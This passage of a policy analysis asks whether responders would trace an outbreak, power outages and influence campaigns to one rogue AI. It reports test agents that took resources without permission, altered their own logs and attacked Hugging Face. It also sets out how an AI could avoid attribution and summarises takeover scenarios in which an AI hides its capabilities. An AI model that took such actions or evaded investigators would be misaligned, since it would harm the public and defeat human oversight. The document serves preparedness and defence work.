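Easterly's historical examples can't show how often such a council would be right. The Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown all followed warnings that people had discounted, but she chose them because a disaster followed. The examples don't include warnings that sounded just as serious and came to nothing. Her requirement that the council record evidence against each scenario is therefore important. Her rule that it consider acting before it is certain also makes most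 sense for measures that take little effort, such as asking two agencies to search each other's files.

### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has suggested a common scale for judging how serious AI incidents are. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts list in advance the behaviours, called indicators, that would point to a threat, and then record actual cases of them, called indications.

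The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that researchers or users have already seen all seven. They propose five warning levels above normal operation:

| Level | What observers have seen |
| --- | --- |
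| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

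A shared list like this could help different developers describe the same behaviour in the same way. Police using ViCLAS had trouble describing behaviour consistently even with one complete case file. The list also fixes in advance what counts as a warning, which makes it harder to read a pattern into that week's events afterwards.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how two careful analysts could assign the same incident very different levels. The agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they took resources without permission, falsified records and harmed an outside company, which suggests level 4. The list does not make clear whether an incident must meet all the level 4 conditions or only one.

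The scale is also of little use until someone knows that an AI system is involved, because an unexplained fever or power failure can't be assigned a level. Even a consistent pattern at level 3 may come from many copies of a model behaving alike without a common plan. The scale would improve how people record and describe AI behaviour, but responders would still need to work out separately whether the same actor was behind different kinds of harm.

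### RAND Europe's recommendations

RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments could prepare for an AI system that escapes human oversight. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers, with few independent checks.

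They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that governments consider mandatory incident reports, set up channels for employees to raise concerns, and share information better between sectors and countries. CNAS (2026), another think tank, made better information flows one of its four priorities after the attack on Hugging Face.

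These measures would mainly help get information out of AI companies. A channel for employees is useful when someone understands a danger and the company ignores it. It would have been less useful at OpenAI in June, because people had not recognised the danger. Mandatory reports would depend less on one person's judgement, but only if the criteria included early signs as well as serious harm.

Somani and colleagues also want governments to share information about computing resources. This could help investigators link incidents more directly, because an AI system running several operations needs computers for all of them. If investigators found that one customer of a cloud company had rented the machines behind both the outages and the campaign, they would have a trace connecting the two. An actor using stolen accounts at many companies would be much harder to find this way.

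The recommendations do not assign anyone to compare AI incidents with disease reports or infrastructure failures. The players in RAND's own exercise asked for a team to trace unfamiliar AI models, but that team would also need to know which incidents to examine.

### What pooling costs

Easterly's council would write classified assessments, which most local epidemiologists and power company engineers could not read, even though their records might contain the missing detail. NBIC deals with a similar problem by removing sensitive information from the versions of its reports that leave the federal government. Agencies could likewise circulate a list of suspicious accounts and servers without explaining why, but if the actor obtained the list, it could stop using them.

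Privacy is also an obstacle. The CDC's agreements protect patients, and states might report less if they thought their records would go to the police or intelligence agencies. GAO's experts described a similar reluctance among dairy farmers, who fear losing sales if the public learns that their animals are sick. Congress is wary too. In the explanatory statement that moved NBIC, it told DHS to report on any system that combines more than two sources and includes information about American citizens. A system that searched health, cyber and social media records would probably fit that description.

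Agencies can reduce this problem by sharing less. The experts at GAO's roundtable suggested a federated system, in which agencies could use more of each other's data with protections in place. Investigators looking for a shared trace might not need medical records. In Oregon, the strongest evidence was the vial and the purchase records, neither of which came from a patient's file. An agency could ask whether a particular buyer or account appears in another agency's records and receive only a yes or no.

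More reports also mean more work. If Easterly's council reviewed 40 incidents a week instead of 20, it would have 780 possible pairs to consider instead of 190, and the number of true links might not change. Staff who spend time on weak matches have less for urgent calls. CDC officials told GAO that they still rely on alert doctors, who can telephone a health department before the routine data arrive.

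An office could limit its workload by comparing only rare traces, such as an unusual server name, and ignoring those that thousands of organisations share. It would raise fewer false alarms, but it could miss an actor who used only popular services.

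## Would an outbreak, outages and influence campaigns be traced to one AI?

An office that compares rare traces depends on epidemiologists, cyber analysts and platform staff to find them. Each group has methods for connecting similar events, such as two intrusions or two cases of the same disease, but nobody designed those methods to connect a disease with a power failure.

### Telling a deliberate outbreak from a natural one

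Epidemiologists identify the microbe behind an outbreak to learn how it spreads and which drugs work against it. *Methods used in microbial forensics and epidemiological investigations for stronger health systems* contrasts this with microbial forensics, which is used to establish who was responsible. A forensic laboratory tries to identify the microbe down to the sub-strain, because a precise match might lead to a particular collection or person. Someone therefore has to decide when an outbreak is strange enough to justify forensic work.

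In *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*, Grunow and Finke (2002) proposed a way to decide whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. They used it to analyse an outbreak in Kosovo in 1999 and 2000 of tularemia, a bacterial disease people usually catch from wild animals or ticks. Kosovo had just been through a war, and local representatives and relief organisations had discussed whether the outbreak was natural.

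A German paper for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 2004) describes how investigators score an outbreak on criteria weighted by importance. The criteria cover the political, military and social situation in the region, the features of the pathogen, and how the disease spreads and affects patients. The political criteria could be a weakness when an outbreak, outages and influence campaigns happen together. They make sense when the possible attackers are states or armed groups already known to be hostile, but an AI system that nobody suspects would add no points.

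Adding points can do the same job as Bayes' rule, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + sum of log(likelihood ratios)

The points in these tools don't correspond to likelihood ratios. If one point stood for a ratio of 10 and two points for 100, an analyst could add them up. *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics* compares the points to scores on a questionnaire. Koch, Lopes and colleagues (2020), in *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism*, note that researchers set all the criteria and weightings by studying past outbreaks and attacks.

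Their review goes through the usual clues and finds exceptions to nearly all of them. These are some of its examples:

| Clue | Attacks that had it | Natural outbreaks that had it | Attacks that lacked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pathogen on official lists of dangerous agents | Anthrax letters, 2001; Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, 1993 | Ebola in West Africa, 2014; plague in Madagascar, 2017 | Oregon, 1984; poisoned pastries at an American laboratory, 1996 |
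| A new or altered pathogen | None | *E. coli* in Europe, 2011; SARS, 2003 | All |
| An unusual place or season | Anthrax letters | Ebola in West Africa; H1N1 influenza, 2009 | None listed |
| Several starting points | Anthrax letters; Oregon | Tularemia in Kosovo; plague in Madagascar | Aum Shinrikyo; the pastries |
| Unusually fast or wide spread | None | H1N1 influenza; Zika | All |

None of the attacks in the review involved a strange new pathogen that spreads very fast, which is what many people would expect of a deliberate outbreak. There have been few attacks and none by a capable AI, so this doesn't show what an AI would choose. But because the review includes no such attack, nobody could have calibrated a scoring tool on one.

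The tools also seem to miss many attacks. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* reports that the Grunow and Finke criteria had low sensitivity when researchers tried them on historical events, meaning they missed many of the outbreaks that were not natural. Few people in public health know about the criteria, and agencies do not routinely use them. *Discernment between deliberate and natural infectious disease outbreaks* (2007) tested them on real attacks, an accidental release, outbreaks rightly or wrongly alleged to be deliberate, and an invented scenario. According to Koch and colleagues, researchers have since revised one such method, but nobody has shown that it works on an outbreak in progress.

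Accidents are a further difficulty. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019 using differentiation method* criticizes two other methods for having no category for them. Its own method gave 17 points to an accidental release and 12 to a natural outbreak of a new or re-emerging pathogen. The whole difference came from five one-point items, one of which, the sophistication of the perpetrator, did not apply to a natural outbreak. Another analyst could have changed the result by judging a few items differently, so the totals do little to settle a disputed origin.

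### New York, 1999

In the summer of 1999, many birds, especially crows, were dying in and around New York City. In late August, a specialist at Flushing Hospital in Queens reported several elderly patients with signs of encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) and unusual muscle weakness. GAO's *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000) gives an almost daily account of how investigators came to realise that one virus had caused both the bird deaths and the patients' illnesses.

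On 3 September, the CDC announced that the patients had St. Louis encephalitis, a viral disease that mosquitoes carry from birds to people. The city began controlling mosquitoes the same day and also contacted the FBI, in case the outbreak was a crime. That weekend, a city epidemiologist heard about the dead birds from callers to a public hotline and wondered if the two outbreaks were connected. Animal health officials who had read about the patients in the news wondered the same thing. But on 10 September, a CDC ecologist told the city that the outbreaks were probably coincidental.

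This was reasonable if the diagnosis was right, because St. Louis encephalitis was not known to kill birds and something else had to be killing them. But the dead birds were also evidence against the diagnosis. Suppose there was a 2% chance that the patients had an unfamiliar virus instead, that such a virus would kill birds in the same area one time in five, and that birds would die there for an unrelated reason one time in a hundred. The dead birds then raise the 2% to about 29%, which would have justified testing for other viruses at once. The CDC's laboratory in Colorado was one of only two or three in the country that could identify West Nile virus, but it did not test for it at first because its initial result had fit St. Louis encephalitis.

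People who suspected a link had trouble getting anyone to check it. On 9 September, the Bronx Zoo's head pathologist telephoned the Colorado laboratory, where a section chief told her it was the wrong place for exotic birds. Four days later, the CDC ecologist asked the zoo for blood from live birds. The zoo refused, to avoid stressing them further, and offered samples from dead birds instead. He said he could not take them because he was testing live birds. By the middle of the month, two federal animal laboratories had isolated a virus from the dead birds but lacked the materials to identify it. One agreed to send it to Colorado but waited four days, on the CDC's advice, so that the package would not be in transit over a weekend.

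The laboratories were also very busy. The Colorado laboratory normally received 10 to 20 specimens a year from New York State, but in 1999 it received more than 1,200. Its staff focused on identifying which patients had St. Louis encephalitis, so they had less time to question whether the outbreak was St. Louis encephalitis at all.

The city's head of communicable diseases learned only on 22 September that a state pathologist was finding encephalitis in the birds. The next day, 19 days after the city epidemiologist first considered a link, the CDC found a virus like West Nile in the birds and strong signs of it in samples from patients. A researcher in California testing brain tissue for the state reached a similar result on 24 September. GAO concluded that the animal evidence was critical to the timing of the correct diagnosis. The CDC thought this exaggerated the importance of the animal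 evidence, since tests on patients were also beginning to rule out St. Louis encephalitis.

Laboratories could settle the question because they had samples of the same kind from both outbreaks. Microbes pick up small genetic changes as they multiply, so two samples with very few differences probably have a recent common ancestor. Investigators can use this to tell whether patients in different cities belong to one outbreak, and to find a strain's closest known relatives. The closest known relative of the New York virus came from a goose found in Israel in 1998. That suggested where the virus had come from, but not whether a traveller, a bird or a mosquito had brought it. In October, a media report suggested that somebody had released the virus deliberately, but the CIA looked into the claim and found no evidence for it.

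Genomes can also contain signs of laboratory work. But *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns against treating genomic data alone as proof of an accident or an attack. Someone can release an ordinary strain, as the poisoners in Oregon did. Investigators also can't match a virus's genome to the records of a failed power network, so even a perfect genome would not connect the outbreak with the outages or the influence campaigns.

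### Grouping intrusions

Engineers responding to an outage first need evidence that somebody broke in. Much of that evidence is on the affected machines, and wiping them to restore service can destroy it. If the engineers find an intruder, analysts can compare the intruder's infrastructure, tools and behaviour with those seen in other intrusions.

Infrastructure means the servers, internet addresses, domain names and accounts the intruder used. An address at a large hosting company is weak evidence, because the company may have rented it to somebody else the week before. The name of a private server is much stronger evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found. When analysts compare tools, they look for reused code, the same encryption keys or the same programming mistakes. A match on a widely used program such as ARTEX is weak evidence. Behaviour includes which systems the intruder looks for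 first, how it hides its activity and what it takes.

Analysts often give a new group of intrusions a provisional label, and merge it with a known group only after finding several independent matches. They can then study the intrusions together without saying who was responsible, and separate them again if the link turns out false.

An AI system could make this work much harder by writing a new program for each target, so its intrusions might look like the work of several groups. Analysts used to human hackers might also attribute separate criminals' attacks to one author, because two criminals who use the same model may get similar code and plans from it. A habit that comes from the model helps to identify the model, but not whoever is giving it orders. If one intruder in ten uses that model, the habit can raise the odds of a single author by a factor of at most about 10.

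### Connecting false accounts

Social media companies can see account information that other users can't, such as the phone numbers and email addresses people signed up with, the devices and internet addresses they use, and their payments for advertisements. The companies can also see whether accounts repeatedly share the same links at the same time. Staff usually start with an account they already know is fake and look for others that have something in common with it.

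Comparing accounts with one known false account produces far fewer accidental matches than comparing every pair of accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 50 chance on any day of sharing the same obscure link within a minute of each other. If the days are independent, the chance of a match on five days in a row is about 1 in 312 million. A platform with 10 million accounts has about 50 trillion pairs, so roughly 160,000 unrelated pairs would still match. If staff compare one known false account with the other 10 million, they should expect only about 0.03 accidental matches. The days are unlikely to be independent, since two supporters of the same football club may follow the same news for years.

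Copied text used to be a useful clue too, but a language model can easily write the same message in many ways. Platforms therefore have to rely more on devices, payments and timing.

AI companies may have evidence from when the incidents were being prepared. If a customer asks a model for hundreds of posts in different voices, the company's logs can contain the requests and the customer's account and payment details. If the same customer also asks for help breaking into a power company, the AI company has evidence about both the influence campaign and the outages before it speaks to anyone else. But there may be no such customer when an AI is acting on its own, and an AI running on machines its developer doesn't control would leave the developer no logs.

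### Traces that could cross the strands

The most useful traces would be things that all three operations need, whatever their methods.

| Trace | Where it might appear | Who holds it | What might prompt a comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments | Laboratory supplies, rented servers, advertisements | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, sellers | A police request or a fraud alert |
| Hired intermediaries | Errands, borrowed identities, jobs inside a company | The people themselves, freelance and messaging platforms | An arrest, or a worker who reports a strange employer |
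| Cloud accounts | Break-ins, false accounts, the AI itself | Cloud companies | A complaint from a victim |
| Model logs | Requests or agent records that concern several strands | The AI developer, or whoever runs the model | An internal alert, or an outside question about a specific account |
| Timing | Events that follow each other closely | Each agency has part of it | Somebody putting all the dates on one list |

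Payments and intermediaries probably offer the best chance of connecting the outbreak to the other incidents. Even without understanding viruses or computer networks, a bank can see that one account paid for both the outbreak and an outage. A hired helper who knows very little about the plan could still give police the employer's name, messages or payment details. If two people arrested in different cities describe the same unseen employer, police can connect their cases.

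Three kinds of trouble starting in the same week would be weak evidence of a single source, but more precise timing could be much stronger evidence. Suppose a fake account names the disease and describes it correctly in detail two days before any laboratory has identified it. Among thousands of rumours from frightened people, one might name the right disease by chance, but a detailed and correct description would be hard to explain as a guess. The platform would know when the post was made and the health department would know when the disease was diagnosed, but neither would have much reason to ask the other.

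The same difficulty applies to most rows of the table. A fraud alert, an arrest or a complaint gives investigators a reason to look more closely at one incident. A detective who arrests a courier will probably ask for his bank records, but has no obvious reason to send the account number to people who study political propaganda.

### Why the link might be missed

Responders might miss the link because each incident would have a familiar explanation. Most outbreaks are natural, many outages follow a failed update, and governments regularly run fake online accounts. Investigators who already have a plausible explanation have less reason to look for another. In New York, a mistaken diagnosis delayed the right one for nearly three weeks, although both outbreaks were in the same area and several people had suggested a connection. A link between an outbreak and a power failure would probably be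 harder to spot, since they have much less in common.

An AI would also have no need to claim responsibility. Terrorists often want publicity, and a government trying to force concessions has to tell its opponent what it wants, but an AI that wanted to weaken people's ability to resist it might gain nothing from being identified. It could use separate money, machines and helpers for each operation, and if it understood how investigators work, it would know which overlaps to avoid.

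The influence campaign could even discredit the correct explanation. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, warn that an outbreak of unclear origin can lead to speculation about an attack, and that active manipulation of information is likely to increase such concerns. If thousands of fake accounts say that the disease is a weapon, a careful official may well dismiss the claim as propaganda, even if it is true.

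An AI could also persuade a person to release the pathogen. Police who then arrest somebody with access to it, a motive and incriminating messages may consider the case solved without looking for an AI.

### What published scenarios assume

Several writers' stories about how an AI might take over include assumptions about whether anyone would notice. The writers decided what each character would find out, so the stories are not evidence about what would happen.

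SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarises their story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, obtains money and computing power, alters logs, works through human helpers and sabotages rival companies. Later, an epidemic begins at a virology institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher, who says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested, but in his logs the AI repeatedly warns him against it. Doctors then use copies of Sable's smaller successor to design treatments.

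In this story, investigators find a laboratory, a suspect and records that seem to clear the AI, Sable. Nobody in SuperSummary's account connects the epidemic with the stolen computing power or the trouble at rival companies. Sable also avoids looking too capable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove a famous mathematical conjecture but doesn't, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

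Yudkowsky and Soares say the details are only illustrations, and that their one real prediction is that humanity would lose to a superhuman AI. They also doubt that people would act on warnings they did notice. *Will there be warning shots*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, recalls an old argument that the world would surely pay attention if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape, then lists cases of such behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky's institute does not expect a warning clear enough to be worth waiting for. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against the gloomiest version of this view, since companies and outside researchers published investigations within weeks. But the agents in that attack had left plenty of records, and nobody had died.

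AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, assumes that people do notice, but in a different way. Staff at the fictional company OpenBrain discover that their AI has been lying about research that could expose its real aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry, although the evidence is still speculative. In one ending, recounted in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), the company learns that the model is working against it and shuts it down. In the other, the company carries on, wrongly thinking it has solved the problem, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*.

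In AI 2027, the developer's own researchers catch the AI by studying the model, so no health department or power company has to connect any incidents. AI 2027 reports that its writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This may have made the story more plausible, but it did not test whether a real company would discover its AI's lie.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning shot must make an impression and come early enough for people to respond. By that standard, officials could correctly trace the outbreak, outages and influence campaigns to one AI and still be too late.

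### Why the link might be recognised

Responders might recognize the incidents as the work of one AI because three operations take a lot of work to keep separate. The AI needs money, computers, accounts and probably people for each, and investigators may need only one rare match to link two of them. Suppose there are 20 traces that could connect two of the operations, each with a 5% chance that somebody will find it and compare it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the chance for each trace is only 0.5%, the total falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the traces are independent, but if no office checks whether the incidents are connected, all 20 will probably go unnoticed.

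Cloud companies and AI developers keep some records for billing and security, so investigators can go back to them after a tip. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two breaches on the day they exchanged details. Software can quickly search a million records for an account name, but getting permission to search and knowing which name to look for are harder.

Real AI agents have not been very good at keeping their work separate. The agents at OpenAI shared stolen credentials and repeatedly used the same package server, and later agents reused a key that earlier agents left behind. Reusing something that works saves effort, so even a more careful AI might do it sometimes. But the agents in July were trying to do well on a test, and an AI that expected investigators to look for it might behave differently.

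Governments could make it harder for an AI to hide its role. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests requiring all DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they are not making anything known to be dangerous, and greatly improving internet security. Checks like these could stop an attack, and would also create records that investigators could search afterwards.

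Officials are also much quicker to think of AI than they used to be, as they showed in November 2026. This could help, because suspicion often leads people to compare two files. But suspicion alone is weak evidence that AI was responsible. If officials would suspect AI in 80% of the bad weeks it caused and in 40% of those it did not, their suspicion would only double the odds that it was responsible.

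### Two strands before three

These arguments are stronger for some kinds of incident than for others. Cyber analysts and platform staff both work with accounts, addresses and servers, and some companies employ both. Both groups already expect some hostile actors to combine hacking with propaganda, as Russia did in 2016. Epidemiologists work with samples and patients, so they can share little that a cyber analyst could search for.

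Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody connects the outages with the campaign, a 10% chance that somebody connects the outbreak with the outages, and a 10% chance that somebody connects it with the campaign. Any two of these connections are enough to join all three strands. If they are independent, the possible results are:

| Result | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Outages and campaign connected, outbreak left out | 49% |
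| Nothing connected | 32% |
| All three connected | 12% |
| Outbreak connected with only one other strand | 7% |

Investigators would then be about four times as likely to connect only the outages and the campaign as to connect all three incidents. The numbers are invented, but any similar set in which the outbreak is much the hardest to connect would rank the outcomes in the same order. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because investigators who had found one actor behind two incidents might well ask what else it had done that week, which would raise the 12% chance of connecting all three.

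### From one actor to one AI

Even investigators who linked the outbreak, the outages and the influence campaigns might blame the wrong kind of actor. A payment, a rented server or a hired courier looks much the same whether a person or an AI arranged it. Investigators would most readily conclude that a government or a well-funded criminal group was responsible, and signs that somebody had used an AI model would fit that conclusion.

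Responders might recognise an AI by its speed, since an intruder that works on hundreds of systems at once without rest is unlikely to be a small team of people typing commands. Hugging Face recognised AI agents from such activity but did not know who was running them. To show that the AI was following its own plan, investigators would need records of its actions and the instructions it received. The developer or the owner of the machines might have these, although some of OpenAI's agents altered their records.

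Several steps have not been publicly tested. Nobody has shown that a health department using a scoring tool would recognise a deliberate outbreak while it was happening. No published exercise has tested whether health, cyber and platform staff, given separate files, would compare them. OpenAI matched a few credentials and a server name to its own records, but nobody has tried this with a laboratory order or a courier's description of an employer. It is also unclear how investigators would distinguish an AI acting alone from one following a person's instructions if that person had deleted them.

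## How a missed or false connection changes the response

Investigators may need months to establish whether an AI was following its own plan, but responders have to treat patients and restore power in the meantime. If agencies suspected that one AI was behind the outbreak, the outages and the influence campaigns, they would change only some of their first steps. The comparison below is an inference from past emergencies and published guidance, not a description of any agency's plan.

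| Task | First steps if agencies treat the strands as separate | First steps if they suspect one AI | The same in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment and disease control | Look for a natural source | Also look for further releases, jointly with the police | Identify the microbe, treat patients, trace contacts |
| Restoring systems | Undo the latest change and restart quickly | Copy the evidence, remove the intruder, then reconnect in stages | Keep hospitals, water and emergency calls working |
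| Trust in communication channels | Use ordinary email and telephones | Plan on separate devices and confirm unusual orders by calling back | Have a backup channel ready |
| The AI's computing resources | Each victim locks out its own intruder, and platforms close false accounts | Compare servers, accounts and payments across the strands, then isolate the machines in control | Keep logs and cancel stolen passwords |
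| Contact with the developer | None, unless the evidence already points to a model | Send account names, server names and times to several developers | Developers keep their own records |
| Dealings with other states | Share health data, and look for a state behind the false accounts | Ask other states, including suspects, to check their networks | Warn other countries about the disease |

A link between the incidents matters least for treating patients, who need the same drugs whoever released the microbe, as the Brentwood postal workers did in 2001. Some protections for computer networks are also worth having whether or not the incidents are linked, and players in RAND's exercise listed several.

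Repairs would differ more, because an engineer who blames a failed update wants to undo it within hours, while one who suspects an intruder has to work more slowly. American organisations learned this after the SolarWinds break-ins of 2020, in which intruders hid code in updates to widely used network software. CISA warned in *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* that removing the intruders completely would mean disconnecting a network from the internet for several days. Its *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told the worst-affected organisations not to discuss the work on any compromised system, where intruders could read the repair plans and prepare for them.

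Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the measures for isolating an AI into three classes by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, the next restrict whole networks or cloud regions, and the most drastic shut down power and production. He expects few intermediate cases, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many.

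Responders would also have to guess which developer to call, so they would probably send the same list of accounts and servers to several. Players in RAND's exercise found that mobilising against China was incompatible with working with it. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does list AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But the plan lists each separately, which may not help anyone notice that an epidemic and a cyberattack have the same cause.

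### When responders miss the link

Agencies that treat the strands as separate would compete for the same staff and money. State and local governments rely heavily on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and other federal agencies in major disasters, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025), so a city with an outbreak and a city without power would probably ask for some of the same people. When Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the US Southeast less than two weeks apart in autumn 2024, FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, more than ever before, and some of them were not fully trained. GAO found that only 4% of FEMA's main field workforce was available that November. FEMA then lost 9.5% of its active employees in the first five months of 2025, according to Government Executive (2025).

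Everybody knew about both hurricanes, so that shortage came from having two disasters at once, not from a missed link. Recognising one AI behind three incidents would not create more staff, but it would presumably change who gets them. Officials would have little reason to send specialists to examine a rented server instead of helping a city without water, unless they knew that the server was helping to keep the water off.

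Responders also tend to turn their attention to visible damage before its source. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands payment, spread through England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS England first concentrated on emergency care. Twenty of the 25 infected acute trusts, which run hospitals, kept treating urgent patients throughout the weekend. Working out the cause and scale of the attack took longer than it would have after a transport accident. On the evening of 12 May, a cybersecurity researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more computers.

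Putting patients first was right, but the attack would have done more damage if nobody had dealt with the program itself. In the three-part case, the machines directing all three parts might sit in a rented data centre where nothing seems wrong. Hospitals, power companies and platforms would each repair their own damage and leave those machines running. This is an inference, but in a similar case, Hugging Face had locked out OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI began stopping the test that produced them.

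If responders don't fully remove an intruder, it can also disrupt the systems they restore. After SolarWinds, CISA warned that incomplete removal would leave networks at substantial risk of long-term undetected activity, according to HealthITSecurity's *DHS CISA Shares Remediation, Risk Guidance for SolarWinds Compromise*. At OpenAI, agents were back on the internet a day after tests resumed on a rebuilt server. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting restrictions before removing a rogue AI puts responders back where they started. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and revives the AI once restrictions ease. Nobody has seen an AI do this, so OpenAI's experience is better evidence.

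Finally, officials who don't think of an AI may blame a state. Intelligence services already look for foreign governments behind false accounts, so a government suspected of running the campaigns would become a suspect for the outages too. The FBI also looked abroad for the sender of the anthrax letters before it named an American. By inference, the mistake would be most harmful if the AI were running in the accused country's data centres and that country stopped cooperating. Officials could make this mistake even after correctly linking all three strands.

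### When responders see a link that isn't there

WannaCry also gives some idea of how needless shutdowns affect an organization's work. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, but the NHS classed 46 of those as not infected. Some had switched off email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice had not reached them in time. Staff used pen and paper for work they normally did on computers. The National Audit Office reports no instance of the program spreading through NHSmail, the health service's email system.

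Boiten and Wall, two British academics, point out that the NHS switched off email before arranging an alternative, so staff improvised with telephones and WhatsApp. The 46 trusts' caution was understandable, because the attack was real and a few of them had some infected devices. A false link could lead organisations to take the same precautions when nobody is attacking them.

Larger shutdowns would do far more harm. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers shutting down the internet worldwide. Without preparation, this would cause massive economic damage, and a capable AI might still find other routes for its messages. Responders would also have to coordinate without the internet. Vermeer suggests cutting power to one group of data centres as a less damaging option when responders know which machines to target.

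The most extreme option Vermeer examines is exploding nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics on the ground. He thinks it is probably not viable, partly because it would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If officials used it after mistaking three unrelated incidents for the work of an AI, they could start a nuclear war over a threat that did not exist.

A false alarm might also be hard to end. Gruetzemacher recommends keeping each measure against a hostile AI in place until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone. If responders had wrongly linked the incidents to one AI, they would search and find nothing, just as they would if an AI were hiding well. This suggests that officials could keep a needless shutdown going for longer than a necessary one, because there would be no intruder to find and remove.

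In medicine, suspicion of a rare and frightening cause has delayed ordinary care. From July to November 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the CDC answered inquiries about 650 people in the United States who might have had the disease, four of whom did. *Clinical Inquiries Regarding Ebola Virus Disease Received by CDC* (Karwowski, Meites and colleagues, 2014) reports that hospitals sometimes put off blood counts, malaria tests and scans until they had ruled out Ebola. At least two people who tested negative died of other causes, though the CDC does not say whether delays contributed.

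As alarm spread among professionals, inquiries to the CDC rose from about 10 a week before it confirmed the first American case on 30 September to 227 in the busiest week of October. Three quarters of all the inquiries concerned people who had neither been to an affected country nor had contact with a patient. The caution also had benefits, since the system identified all four patients. Doctors could dismiss most people's fears by checking their travel history. If officials announced that an AI had released a disease in several cities, doctors would have no such simple test, and many more people would probably be worried.

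People wrongly suspected of having one disease often have another that needs treatment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The etiology of Ebola virus disease-like illnesses in Ebola virusnegative patients*, studied 278 people in Sierra Leone whom doctors had suspected of having Ebola but who tested negative. About 44% had malaria, 16% had HIV, 13% had Lassa fever and 12% had tuberculosis. A hospital that tested only for Ebola would have missed all of these. The study did not cover engineering, but engineers could make a similar mistake by searching for an AI while a badly configured router goes on flooding the network.

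### When to act on a suspicion

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a bacterial infection. At some probability of infection, the expected benefit of an antibiotic equals its expected harm, and above that threshold the doctor should prescribe it. *The threshold model revisited* attributes the classic version of this rule to Pauker and Kassirer.

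The same reasoning applies to precautions against an AI. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right and C the cost of acting needlessly. Let L be the net loss avoided if the suspicion is right, which means the damage prevented minus the cost of the measure itself. As with mobilising against China, acting is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

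Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same rule as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where L is the benefit and C is the harm.

Suppose L is 999, in any unit that suits the case. Asking health, cyber and platform staff to search their files for each other's account and server names might cause a loss of 1, so it is justified when p is above 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Disconnecting a data centre that hospitals and banks use might cause a loss of 100, so it is justified when p is above 100/1,099, or about 9%.

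In the opening example, the three strands alone gave a probability of about 0.5% that one hostile actor was behind them. That is high enough to justify the search but not to justify disconnecting the data centre. One in 200 such weeks would involve a hostile actor. Searching every week would waste 199 units in the other weeks and save 999 in that one, while disconnecting the data centre every week would waste 19,900 to save the same amount.

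With a shared trace, the probability rose to 84%, which justifies both measures. Expressed in odds, the rule is that acting is worthwhile when the odds exceed C/L, which is easier to compare with Bayes' rule. At odds of 1 to 200, officials can justify spending up to about 5 units, and at 5 to 1, up to about 5,000. A trace that multiplies the odds by 1,000 therefore also multiplies the highest justifiable cost by 1,000.

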